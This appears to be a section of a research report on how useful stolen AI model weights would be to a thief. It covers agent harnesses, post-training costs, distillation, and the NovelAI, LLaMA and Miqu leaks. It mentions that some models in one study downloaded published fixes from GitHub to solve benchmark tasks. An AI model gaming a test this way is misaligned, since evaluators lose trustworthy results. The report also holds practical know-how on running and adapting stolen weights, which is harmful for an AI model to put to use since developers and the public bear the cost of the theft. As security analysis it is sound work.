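*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da et al., 2026) tested three open-weight models on 642 programming tasks, using the free harnesses mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. Changing the harness changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points, Kimi K3's by 1.7 and Inkling's by 7.5. The task explained 32% of the variance in success or failure, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Nearly all of the rest was unexplained variation between runs.

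The 0.3% makes the effect look smaller than it is. A yes-or-no result with an average success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p), so a factor that explains a share r of the variance typically moves the success rate by

√(r × p(1 − p)).

The average success rate was about 94%, so the typical effect was 1.3 percentage points for the harness, about a third of the model's 3.9. All nine combinations scored between 84% and 98%, which left little room for a good harness to raise the score.

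Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 on 50 command-line tasks in the free harnesses Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands. Scores differed by at most 8 points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, OpenCode averaged 1,147,740 tokens per solved task and Goose averaged 28,142.

This token gap is probably exaggerated. Goose's figure is about 750 tokens per turn, which seems too few for a harness that resends the instructions and the conversation each turn. OpenCode's count includes repeated text read from the cache. Vats and Golev note that the harnesses report tokens differently but consider the ratio reliable. Liu and Han calculated costs from detailed token counts and found smaller gaps. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest,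 while with Claude Opus 5.5 it cost 8% more.

Liu and Han also repeated identical runs to see how much results vary by chance. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as a second run in the same harness. Switching models changed 26%. On 445 other tasks, the results ruled out a difference of more than 5 points in eight of twelve comparisons between two harnesses.

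There were exceptions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks.

METR, a research organization that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did no better in their developers' own harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, than in METR's default harnesses.

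### Why the results disagree

| Study | Models | Tasks | Runs per combination | Difference between harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard | 2025 models from several companies | 50 | Mostly 1 | Up to 48 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 | 100 | 2 | 8.5 to 13 points |
| Lewis, small window | Four open-weight models | 169 | 1 | 5 to 18 points |
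| Lewis, large window | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 169 | 1 | 0.6 points |
| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus, MiniMax M2.5 | 50 | 1 | 0 to 8 points |
| Dan and colleagues | GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, Inkling | 642 | 1 | 0.9 to 7.5 points |
| Liu and Han, larger task set | Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 | 391 to 445 | 1 or 2 | 0.2 to 9.2 points |

Some of the large gaps probably come from harnesses that did not fit the model or the benchmark. Liu and Han cite a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that connects it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a complete one. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini each solved at least 44% of the tasks in one harness and at most 6% in the other. That looks more like a technical incompatibility than a loss of ability. On three other benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found crashed browsers, missing files or similar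 obstacles in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

The CORE-Bench result fits this explanation. Opus 4.5 did nearly twice as well in Claude Code as in CORE-Agent, but METR saw no advantage for Claude Code over METR's own harnesses. CORE-Agent dates from 2024 and probably limited the performance of a much newer model.

Stronger models also seem to need less help. Fan and colleagues compared three sizes of Nemotron-3 and one Mistral model. Keeping a plan helped the weaker models solve more tasks, but mainly reduced cost for the stronger ones. Separate file and search tools helped models that were poor at using a command line, while those that were good at it needed only the command line. The leaderboard's large gaps involve models from 2025. Inkling, the exception in Dan and colleagues' experiment, was the weakest of the three models tested.

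Lewis's results depend on the small context window. The basic harness stopped when the window filled up, so the improved one let the model take about twice as many steps in total. Claude Code and OpenCode already shorten long conversations automatically, so the experiment measures the effect of trimming conversations rather than the difference between two good harnesses.

Chance can explain many of the smaller differences. With 50 tasks and a success rate near 50%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 10 points. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 68% in two runs of the same setup on the leaderboard. Chance could easily produce an 8-point gap in such a test, but is very unlikely to produce a 34-point gap on its own.

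Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores and harnesses that differed greatly, so their finding that the harness mattered more than the model partly reflects those choices. They also limited each run to 50 steps, which may have penalized the simplest harness if it needed more steps to recover from errors.

Web access can also distort comparisons. In Liu and Han's early runs with an open connection, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked the network. In a test without that precaution, a harness with better web tools could score higher because it makes the answers easier to find.

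Together, these experiments suggest that a strong model loses at most a few points when it moves between well-fitted harnesses, but that a badly fitted harness can make it nearly useless.

### What a thief could use instead

A thief can download an open harness such as mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode, OpenHands, Goose, Pi or Codex for free. A thief may also be able to use a closed one. Anyone can install Claude Code, and Liu and Han ran it with six models from other companies through a compatibility layer.

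In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the company had uploaded the original code to NPM, a software distribution service, instead of only the finished version. An early version of the tool had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025. The March leak included neither the weights nor customer data, and Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release.

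Nolan notes that competitors could study the code to improve their own products. The leak probably added little for someone with stolen weights, since the finished program was already available and free harnesses performed about as well. Roy Paz, a security researcher Nolan interviewed, worried more that the code could reveal how Anthropic's internal systems work.

An old copy of a harness would serve a thief almost as well as the current one. Liu and Han cite a study of 35 consecutive releases of one harness. With the model held fixed, the releases brought no significant improvement and nearly doubled token use.

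The thief would still have to fit the harness to the stolen model. OpenCode's poor results with Qwen3.8-27B show what can go wrong. When a response reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way, 33 failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, though the improvement was not statistically significant. An engineer could find the problem by reading the logs, but might first blame the model.

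The interface between the harness and the serving software also needs care, because it can affect the model's performance. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and a widely used standard one. A thief's serving software might support only the standard interface unless the developer's own code came with the weights.

If the first harness works badly, the thief can try others or improve one automatically. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that repeatedly revised a harness for GPT-5.4 and raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.0%. This method needs only a working model and tasks whose results a program can check.

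Memory may be a bigger problem for a thief with few chips. A shorter context window shrinks the KV cache, but Lewis's experiment shows that good trimming then matters much more. Free harnesses include trimming, so the thief would mostly have to choose suitable thresholds.

Some tools also depend on outside services. A web search tool needs a search engine, and a thief who does not build one has to pay a provider that may keep records. Large research projects would also need software to coordinate many agents. None of these experiments tested anything like the groups of thousands of agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, so free harnesses may be a much poorer substitute at that scale.

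### Models trained with particular tools

Developers train models to use tools, so a stolen model might work poorly without the tools it was trained with. OpenAI, for example, trained gpt-oss to use a web browser, a Python tool and functions defined by outside developers. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) describes a wider trend toward training models in interactive environments to plan, use tools and recover from errors. Such training moves some of the harness's work into the weights, which could make a stolen model easier to use if the skills carry over to other tools.

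Some models perform much worse in a different harness. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another, while models without this fine-tuning varied far less. Zhang and colleagues list xAI's Grok 4 as scoring 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-Agent and 72% to 75% in xAI's own harness. The second comparison is weaker evidence, because xAI's harness may simply have been better.

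The tests on Anthropic's recent models show little dependence on the harness. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test, removed its command line in another, and used a year-old version in a third. Each time, Claude Opus 5's score stayed within one task of its usual 35 or 36 out of 45. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also did no better in DeepSeek's own harness (21 of the 45 tasks) than in the other three (19 to 23).

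Forty-five tasks are too few to rule out a loss of several points. The larger set of 391 tasks gives a tighter limit for Claude Opus 5.5, which scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in either of the other harnesses, with 90% intervals of roughly 0 to 4 points. These results cover only programming, and a model trained for unusual tools, such as laboratory equipment, could depend on them more.

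Commercial developers have good reason to avoid such dependence, since their customers connect models to many different tools. The models that lost 29 points were fine-tuned in a single harness. A model that a company trained only for its own systems might be closer to that case.

A thief could often copy the original tools, because a harness that runs on a customer's computer sends its tool definitions from there, and the customer can record them. The definitions for tools that a company uses only internally are harder to get. A thief who had taken only the weights would have to work them out from the calls the model tried to make.

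## Post-training know-how and the ability to build the next model

A finished model's weights already contain the results of post-training, the stage in which the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, reason and use tools. A thief who steals them does not have to repeat that work. The thief needs post-training know-how if the stolen model is unfinished, or to change it substantially or build a successor.

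### Finished models and checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training, so a thief could end up with an early one that needs more training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI, a US nonprofit, trained an open model with 32 billion weights. The main pretraining run took 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024, which comes to about $1.95 million at the paper's price of $2 per chip-hour. Someone with a checkpoint from halfway through that run would have to pay for the other half and find suitable training text.

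A base model has completed pretraining but not post-training. It has learned a great deal but is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may add more questions, as if continuing a list on a web page. A checkpoint from late in post-training is much more useful. Even OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem used an unfinished model.

### Turning a base model into an agent

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the base model to imitate demonstrations, which are good solutions by people or other models. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) compares how many demonstrations were used to train two models with 30 billion weights. The paper's own model, SU-01, concentrates on olympiad problems and was trained on 338,000. Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 was trained on about 26.6 million, which also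 cover programming, tool use, long documents and ordinary conversation. A thief with one narrow purpose could probably manage with far fewer demonstrations than one who wanted a general assistant.

The next step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a grader scores the results. DeepSeek uses a method called GRPO, according to its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and an answer with score rᵢ receives an advantage of

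Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores).

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, and the grader scores success as 1 and failure as 0, each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing. The developer therefore needs thousands of problems that this particular model can solve some of the time, and a grader that it cannot fool. SU-01 trained on 25,000 problems, with eight attempts at each and up to 160,000 tokens per answer.

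Training an agent also requires environments, such as a computer with a faulty program and tests that show whether the agent has fixed it. Each attempt needs a fresh copy of the environment. DeepSeek built its own platform for this, and one cluster runs hundreds of thousands of isolated copies at once.

At this scale, developers run into problems that nobody could detect from the finished weights. DeepSeek's scheduler can interrupt any job to free chips for a more urgent one, so DeepSeek saves every token as the model produces it and continues unfinished answers from there. Restarting them from the beginning, the more obvious solution, would make the model learn from too many short answers, because those are more likely to finish before an interruption. If the chance of interruption were 1% per 1,000 tokens, 98% of 2,000-token answers would finish, compared with 37% of 100,000-token answers.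 A team that didn't know about this bias could train a model that stops reasoning too early, and might never find out why.

DeepSeek repeated the process for each area, including mathematics, programming and agent tasks, to produce specialist models. It then used more than ten of them as teachers for the final model.

### The cost of post-training and failed experiments

The Allen Institute spent about 47 days on the pretraining stages of Olmo 3 and 9 on post-training. It ran each post-training stage several times with different settings, because there is not enough theory to predict which settings will work best for a given base model. The final reinforcement learning runs lasted about five days, including at least a day lost to instability. After releasing the model, the institute continued its best run for another 21 days on 224 chips.

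Most of the computing power used in post-training goes into teaching the model to reason. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) lists 96,561 chip-hours for the last stages of post-training Olmo 3's 32-billion-weight reasoning model, and 7,128 for a version that answers more directly. The reasoning model took 17 times as much energy, mainly because it had to generate so many attempts during training. Its chip-hours were still only 6.5% of the total for the final runs of the Olmo 3 family.

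Developers also need experiments to find out what works. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied how an agent's performance depends on its training data. One part of the study took 324 training runs and about 32,000 chip-hours. Failed runs, pilots and calibration used about 1,000 of the original study's 48,000 chip-hours. Most of the rest went into deliberate comparisons, which someone who already knew the results could skip.

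AI agents can now do some post-training research. In *Athanor* (2026), agents did four days of it at a cost of about $11,800, 9% of which went to their own inference. This was a small test, using just over 1% as many chip-hours as Olmo 3's post-training. A thief could give a stolen model similar work but would still need chips for the experiments.

| Work | Chip-hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
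| Olmo 3 32B post-training, with repeated runs | Up to 221,000 | $442,000 |
| Further reinforcement learning after release | 113,000 | $226,000 |
| Experiments in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* | 61,000 | $122,000 |
| *Athanor* campaign | 3,086 | $11,800 |

The first three costs assume $2 per chip-hour. *Athanor* used a price of $3.49 and included the agents' inference.

Kimi K3 uses about three times as many weights for each token as Olmo 3 32B, so the same post-training would take about three times as much computation and cost a little over $2 million. Frontier developers almost certainly do far more reinforcement learning than this, and on longer tasks. With this post-training, a thief who has a frontier base model would probably get a usable agent, though clearly worse than the developer's finished model.

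Published costs can also mislead because they often cover only the final training run. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million for its earlier model V3 and noted that this excluded previous research and experiments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

### Weights and algorithmic insights

Knowing how to do all this is an example of what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. According to their 2026 RAND report, stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", because the thief can run the model, fine-tune it and profit from it without doing any research. Stolen insights don't include a working model, but they help the thief build models and can remain useful for several generations of models.

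The report gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between answers. Someone who stole the method before it was published could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterward.

A thief needs computing power, data and engineering talent to make full use of a stolen training method. Without them, the thief might sell the method to someone better equipped or use it to fix one particular weakness. The method's value therefore depends on who steals it. A small criminal group would gain little from a better way to pretrain models, while a large AI company could use it in its next training run.

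RAND reached these conclusions by argument rather than by measuring what thieves had gained. Its study drew on 20 experts, ten at a San Francisco workshop in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately. RAND also interviewed eight experts and reviewed published work. Most of the 20 were security specialists, and RAND lists only one with expertise in AI research. The experts judged how feasible attacks were and how well defenses would work, but RAND did not try to quantify the impact of stealing any particular insight. The expert evidence therefore supports RAND's security advice better than its comparison of value.

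That comparison is still convincing as a general rule, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. RAND cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. This includes progress from published research, which a thief can use for free. The value of a company's secrets depends on how far they are ahead of public methods. At the estimated rate, a six-month lead would be equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much computing power. A rival with plenty of chips could make up for that more easily than one with a shortage.

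RAND notes in a footnote that access to a model's weights may also reveal some of the innovations that went into creating or improving them.

### The size of a secret

In *Security Forecast*, which accompanies the *AI 2027* scenario of how AI might develop over the following years, Dean (2025) estimates that a thief would have to move about 2 terabytes to steal a model's weights, but only about 1 kilobyte a month (roughly 170 words of English) to steal important algorithmic secrets. Dean describes the difference as around a million times, but by these figures it is about two billion times.

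Dean assumes that a theft succeeds if the thief gets one kilobyte, a tenth of the most important 10 kilobytes of information from the past month. Dean estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading company had broad access to such information and could probably reproduce it from memory.

Some know-how takes up far more space than a short description, such as the training pipelines RAND mentions, which need tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 bytes per line, 50,000 lines would come to 2 megabytes, a millionth of the size of Dean's weights. Limits on large data transfers would not prevent the loss of either a short description or a complete pipeline.

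A thief needs more existing knowledge to use a shorter secret. For example, a few sentences could explain which reward worked best, but only a team with its own training system and the practical skill to run it could use them.

### What a developer can learn from stolen weights

An AI company that obtained a competitor's weights could study as much of the architecture as the weights reveal and copy promising features in its own models. But the weights don't show which alternatives the competitor tried and rejected. They also don't include the training text, the learning rates, the order of the training stages or the graders that scored the model's answers.

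The company could learn more by using the stolen model as a teacher in distillation, which means training one model, the student, on the output of another. Customers of a closed model normally see only the text it produces. A developer with the weights can also obtain the probability of every possible next token, the model's full written reasoning and the internal states its layers compute.

The teacher's probabilities carry much more information than its text. Suppose it gives one word a probability of 60% and another 40%. Someone with the weights could read both probabilities after running the model once, while someone who saw only the chosen word would need about 2,400 samples of the same choice to estimate them with a standard error of one percentage point.

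DeepSeek uses the full set of probabilities to combine its specialists. The student writes an answer, and for each token in it the software measures how far the student's probabilities p are from the teacher's probabilities q:

D = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) / q(v)],

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Training makes D smaller. Earlier methods estimated it from just the token that the student had chosen. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that this saves computing power but gives noisy results and often makes training unstable.

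A full set of probabilities is too large to store for every token, so DeepSeek saves the teacher's last internal state instead. It multiplies that state by the teacher's output array when it needs the scores used to compute the probabilities. In gpt-oss-120b, the state would take about a seventieth of the space of the full set. This method requires the teacher's output array.

Some of the software a thief would need already exists. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists tools that can compare the teacher's and student's full probabilities, transfer internal states and work when the two models use different tokenizers. But DeepSeek's teachers were versions of its own model, so a stolen model with a different design from the student's would probably be harder to use as a teacher.

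A thief could also train the stolen model further. This would be easier with the developer's training copy than with a copy from an inference server. DeepSeek trains with 32-bit versions of its expert weights but serves them in 4 bits, so a thief with the serving copy would have to start from rounded numbers. The rounding may hardly matter for a small adjustment, but it could harm a long training run.

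### What rivals do to obtain outputs alone

Several AI companies have reportedly put great effort into collecting the output of closed models. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reviews the public evidence. Anthropic reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had together generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute, estimated that these contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. One network operated more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

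Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens of demonstrations to train its reasoning model R1. By CNAS's figures, a third of the text from Claude would be about 8 to 21 times as much. That is a great deal of training data, though not enough to exceed DeepSeek's total "by orders of magnitude", as CNAS writes that it would.

CNAS describes companies using a stronger model to write training problems and solutions, supply step-by-step reasoning, remove errors from existing data, and grade another model's answers during training. A finished model could therefore supply most of what a base model needs in post-training.

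The NSA, CISA and FBI made broader accusations in September 2026. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development. It says the companies extracted billions of tokens and that distillation made development significantly faster and cheaper. It also alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 launched in June 2026 and Kimi K3 was released in July, so the data probably affected only the last weeks of training.

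Some of the advisory's dates are hard to reconcile. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, long after the first versions of both DeepSeek models. The agencies may have meant later versions, but they do not say so. When the White House made a similar claim in April 2026, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

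Nobody outside these companies knows how much distillation improved their models. According to CNAS, testing this directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, and such training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Chinese models do better on science and programming than on abstract puzzles, which might be a result of distillation or of what their developers chose to work on. CNAS argues that capable companies in a competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help. This is good evidence that the distilled data is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the models' ability comes from it.

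### What weights would add

Having the weights would remove most of the obstacles these companies face. US developers close suspicious accounts and often hide their models' reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers, to make them less useful for training. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports White House official Michael Kratsios's warning that distilled models may not keep their abilities as such defenses improve. None of these measures would affect a company running its own copy of the model.

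The safeguards that a developer trains into a model do not bind someone who holds its weights.

Distilling from stolen weights would require more chips, though, because the company would have to generate the text on its own hardware. A hundred of the eight-chip servers in the earlier trillion-weight example would take 13 to 35 days to produce 150 to 400 billion tokens, at a cost of $750,000 to $2 million. The same output would cost $7.5 million to $20 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, although distillers save money by sharing subscriptions, according to the advisory. A stolen copy might therefore be cheaper to use, but it would occupy 800 chips that a Chinese developer could have used for training.

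A rival's gain from a stolen model would also be limited. In its technical report, DeepSeek estimated that its best model was about three to six months behind the leading closed models in reasoning. If that is right, a company in DeepSeek's position already has most of the ability it could copy. Better distillation could help it catch up, but it would need good methods of its own to overtake the original developer.

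### How a stolen copy ages

A stolen model doesn't improve after the theft, but within a year the developer has a newer one. RAND cites estimates that each year better methods triple the effect of a given amount of computing power, while the computing power used to train frontier models grows about fivefold. Together, these trends would give a frontier model trained a year after the stolen one about 15 times as much effective training computation.

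Companies that distill models through public services can keep up with new releases. According to CNAS, Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was distilling an older one, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Someone with stolen weights would have to break in again to get the new model.

If DeepSeek's estimate holds for other developers, published models will match a stolen one in reasoning within about half a year. The thief would then have little advantage over anyone who could download a model for free. DeepSeek was assessing its own product, so the real delay may be longer, particularly for skills that benchmarks measure poorly. An unreleased model would also keep its advantage longer than one that had been on sale for months.

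A thief can keep a stolen model useful for longer by fine-tuning it on recent data or giving it a better harness. To train a better successor, a thief without the developer's training recipe has to rely on published methods or do the research independently. Stolen insights also lose value as other developers discover them or find something better. RAND expects some to remain useful for years and others for only a few weeks.

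## What happened when model weights leaked

At least three times, outsiders have obtained model weights that a company meant to keep private or share with only a few people. Each time, they were running the model within days. But all three models were small by today's standards, and much of their design was already public.

### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service that generates stories and images. Its image model was a retrained and modified version of Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had published in August 2022. The original was cheap to train by frontier standards. In Drennan's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, Stability AI's chief executive said training took 150,000 chip-hours at $4 each, or $600,000.

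On October 6, 2022, an intruder got into NovelAI's code repositories, and files containing more than the weights soon appeared online. Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, complained in a takedown notice to GitHub that a user was distributing "our model and development code". A Chinese user guide, *关于 AUTOMATIC1111/stable-diffusion-webui 的 FAQ*, advises readers to load a configuration file from the leaked folder because it improves the images.

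After the leak, NovelAI described its changes to Stable Diffusion in a technical post. Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into numbers with a text encoder called CLIP and uses the output of CLIP's last layer. NovelAI used the second-to-last layer instead. It also tripled the maximum prompt length to 225 tokens by encoding long prompts in chunks of 75 and joining the results. Neither change adds an array to the weight file. When NovelAI tried the second-to-last layer on the original Stable Diffusion, the images still matched the prompt, though slightly less accurately. Someone who ran the leaked model with the wrong layer would probably also have got decent images and might not have noticed the mistake.

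NovelAI had also developed "hypernetworks", small add-on networks that change the model's style. If c is the encoded prompt, a hypernetwork computes

h(c) = c + W₂W₁c,

leaving out constant terms, and the attention step uses h(c) in place of c to produce its keys and values. The developer of a popular free interface for Stable Diffusion, known as AUTOMATIC, soon added support for these networks. The change, AUTOMATIC, in *added support for hypernetworks*, took about 90 lines of code. Stability AI banned AUTOMATIC from its online community over the affair. According to the community site novelai.dev, Mostaque reportedly accused AUTOMATIC of stealing code, which AUTOMATIC denied. The leaked code was circulating at the time, so the episode doesn't show how long outsiders would have needed with the weights alone.

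By October 10, according to the site's log, the free interface ran on a laptop graphics chip with 4 gigabytes of memory. A setting added the next day brought its images close to those of the official service. Some people used software based on NovelAI's leaked front end instead, but the Chinese guide advised against it because nobody was updating it and it lacked some of the service's prompt features.

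### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on February 24, 2023. It published the code for running the models and a paper on their architecture, but CyberScoop reports that it gave the weights only to researchers approved case by case. On March 3, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The download included the tokenizer and settings files that Meta had prepared for those researchers, so it contained nearly everything needed to deploy the models.

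gHacks' *Brace for impact* reports that the next day, a downloader had the smallest model running in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory. A high-end gaming card has enough memory for that. The 4chan link was not the only source. The developer shawwn told The Verge on March 6 that their copy had come from Facebook itself. Anyone who ran these files with Meta's code had the same model as the approved researchers.

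At first, the larger models still needed data-center hardware. On March 10 the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a free program that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop processor. It stored the weights at about 5 bits each, including scaling factors, which cut the smallest model to about 4 gigabytes and the largest to about 40. Within days someone ran the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobby computer, at roughly ten seconds per token.

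LLaMA was only a base model. On March 13 researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest model that followed instructions. They had used an OpenAI model to generate 52,000 example instructions and answers for less than $500. The training took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. The Stanford team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed their release with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. But it published the examples and the training code, so anyone with the leaked weights could repeat the work.

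Hobbyists soon fine-tuned the leaked model on a single gaming card with a method called LoRA. LoRA leaves an array W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers unchanged and trains two thin arrays beside it, B (4,096 by 8) and A (8 by 4,096). The model then uses W + BA in place of W. For each such array, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

The cheap assistant that appeared ten days after the leak relied on a more capable model to write its training examples. Someone who stole a frontier base model might not have a better model to write such examples.

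### Miqu, January 2024

Around January 28, 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. Three days later Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, confirmed that it was a Mistral model. VentureBeat quotes Mensch blaming "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a company trace a file, but people still ran it.

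Mensch explained that Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2, which Meta had published in July 2023, so the architecture was public. The files were in llama.cpp's format and included the settings and token table, so people could run Miqu with software that hobbyists had begun writing after the LLaMA leak. Most of the remaining information users needed was in the notes to *miqu-1-70b*, where the uploader, miqudev, gave the prompt format and sampling settings and warned users not to change the position encoding.

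That warning was useful because Miqu used a base of 1,000,000 for its position encoding, whereas Llama 2 models normally use 10,000. *Miqu 1 70b Requant iMat* (Nexesenex, 2024) reports the model's perplexity with other bases. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the prediction error L defined earlier, so lower is better.

| Position base | Perplexity on short passages |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (correct) | 4.65 |
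| 500,000 | 4.66 |
| 100,000 | 4.78 |
| 50,000 | 4.88 |
| 10,000 (Llama 2's usual value) | 5.34 |

This is a small real example of recovering a setting by trial and error. A thief without the notes could have found the correct value, because it gives the best score. But 500,000 scores almost as well on passages of 512 tokens, so someone who tested only short texts might have chosen it instead.

### What the quantized copy lacked

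The Mistral upload consisted of three quantized files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, or roughly 3, 4.8 and 5.7 bits per weight. The full-precision weights, which would have taken up about 138 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, never appeared.

Rounding discards information. If a file stores weights in steps of 0.01, a weight of 0.1234 becomes 0.12, and the other digits can't be recovered from the file. According to Featherless' *miqu-1-70b-sf*, the user 152334H had converted the largest file back to 16 bits by January 30. The converted file was larger but contained the same rounded numbers, although an engineer quoted by VentureBeat called it a "good unquantized version". 152334H noted that the converted model's output "roughly (but not entirely)" matched that of the 5-bit file.

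The conversion was still valuable because common training software works with 16-bit files. The conversion's Hugging Face page now lists 25 fine-tuned versions and 50 merges, which combine its weights with those of other models. The first instructions for using it loaded the 16-bit files with Llama 2's public tokenizer and model code. 152334H mentions an earlier conversion in which another user had arranged some arrays wrongly, so outsiders had made a mistake and partly corrected it within two days.

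Rounding to 5 bits probably did little harm, though nobody outside Mistral could compare the copy with the original. The 16-bit conversion scored 75.5% on MMLU, above the 71.7% that DiscoResearch had reported for Mixtral. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in early community tests Miqu mostly equaled or beat Mixtral and sometimes beat Mistral Medium, the company's best commercial model. Many users suspected Miqu was an early version of Mistral Medium, but Mensch called it only "an old model". Mistral AI's *La Plateforme* (2023) describes Mistral Medium as a prototype and doesn't mention Llama 2.

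Nexesenex made smaller versions for people with 48, 36, 24 or 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. One version for 16-gigabyte cards scored 78.1% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text, compared with 86.5% for the smallest of the leaked files.

| | NovelAI | LLaMA | Miqu |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaked | Weights, configuration and code | Weights, settings and tokenizer | Quantized weights, settings and tokenizer |
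| Already public | Stable Diffusion's weights and code | Paper and code | Llama 2's weights and code |
| Strangers running it | Within 4 days | Within 1 day | Within 3 days |
| Hardware | Laptop chip with 4 GB | Gaming card, about 22 GB in use | Cards with 16 to 48 GB in total |
| Quality | Close to the official service | Same as the original at full precision | Probably a slight loss at 5 bits, more in smaller versions |

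### No confirmed weight theft in 2025 or 2026

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case from 2025 or 2026 of a proprietary model's weights being stolen or leaked. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) summarizes two of several incidents that had similar headlines but involved something else: the collection of Claude's output through large numbers of accounts, and the accidental publication of Claude Code's source code.

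In April 2026 an unauthorized group reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reports that the group had been using the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic was investigating a report that the access came through a contractor's systems. Nothing suggests that the group had the weights. The model ran on Anthropic's own chips and software, so the group did not have to supply its own, as a weight thief would. However, Anthropic could cut off the group's access once it discovered it, which it could not do with a stolen copy.

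The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that no theft has happened. The public knows about the NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu leaks because someone posted the files for anyone to download. An intelligence service would have strong reason to keep a stolen model secret, and the developer might not discover the theft or might not announce it.

### How far the cases apply to a frontier model

The leaks show that outsiders can run a small model of known design almost immediately, and that keeping a few settings secret gives little protection. They are otherwise a poor guide to the theft of a closed frontier model.

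Size is the most obvious difference but probably not the most important. At 4.25 bits per weight, Kimi K3 is about 30 times as large as the biggest Miqu file. It needs two servers of data-center chips instead of one or two gaming cards, which means far fewer people could experiment at home with a stolen model of that size. But an organization can easily rent such servers, and outsiders already run published models this large.

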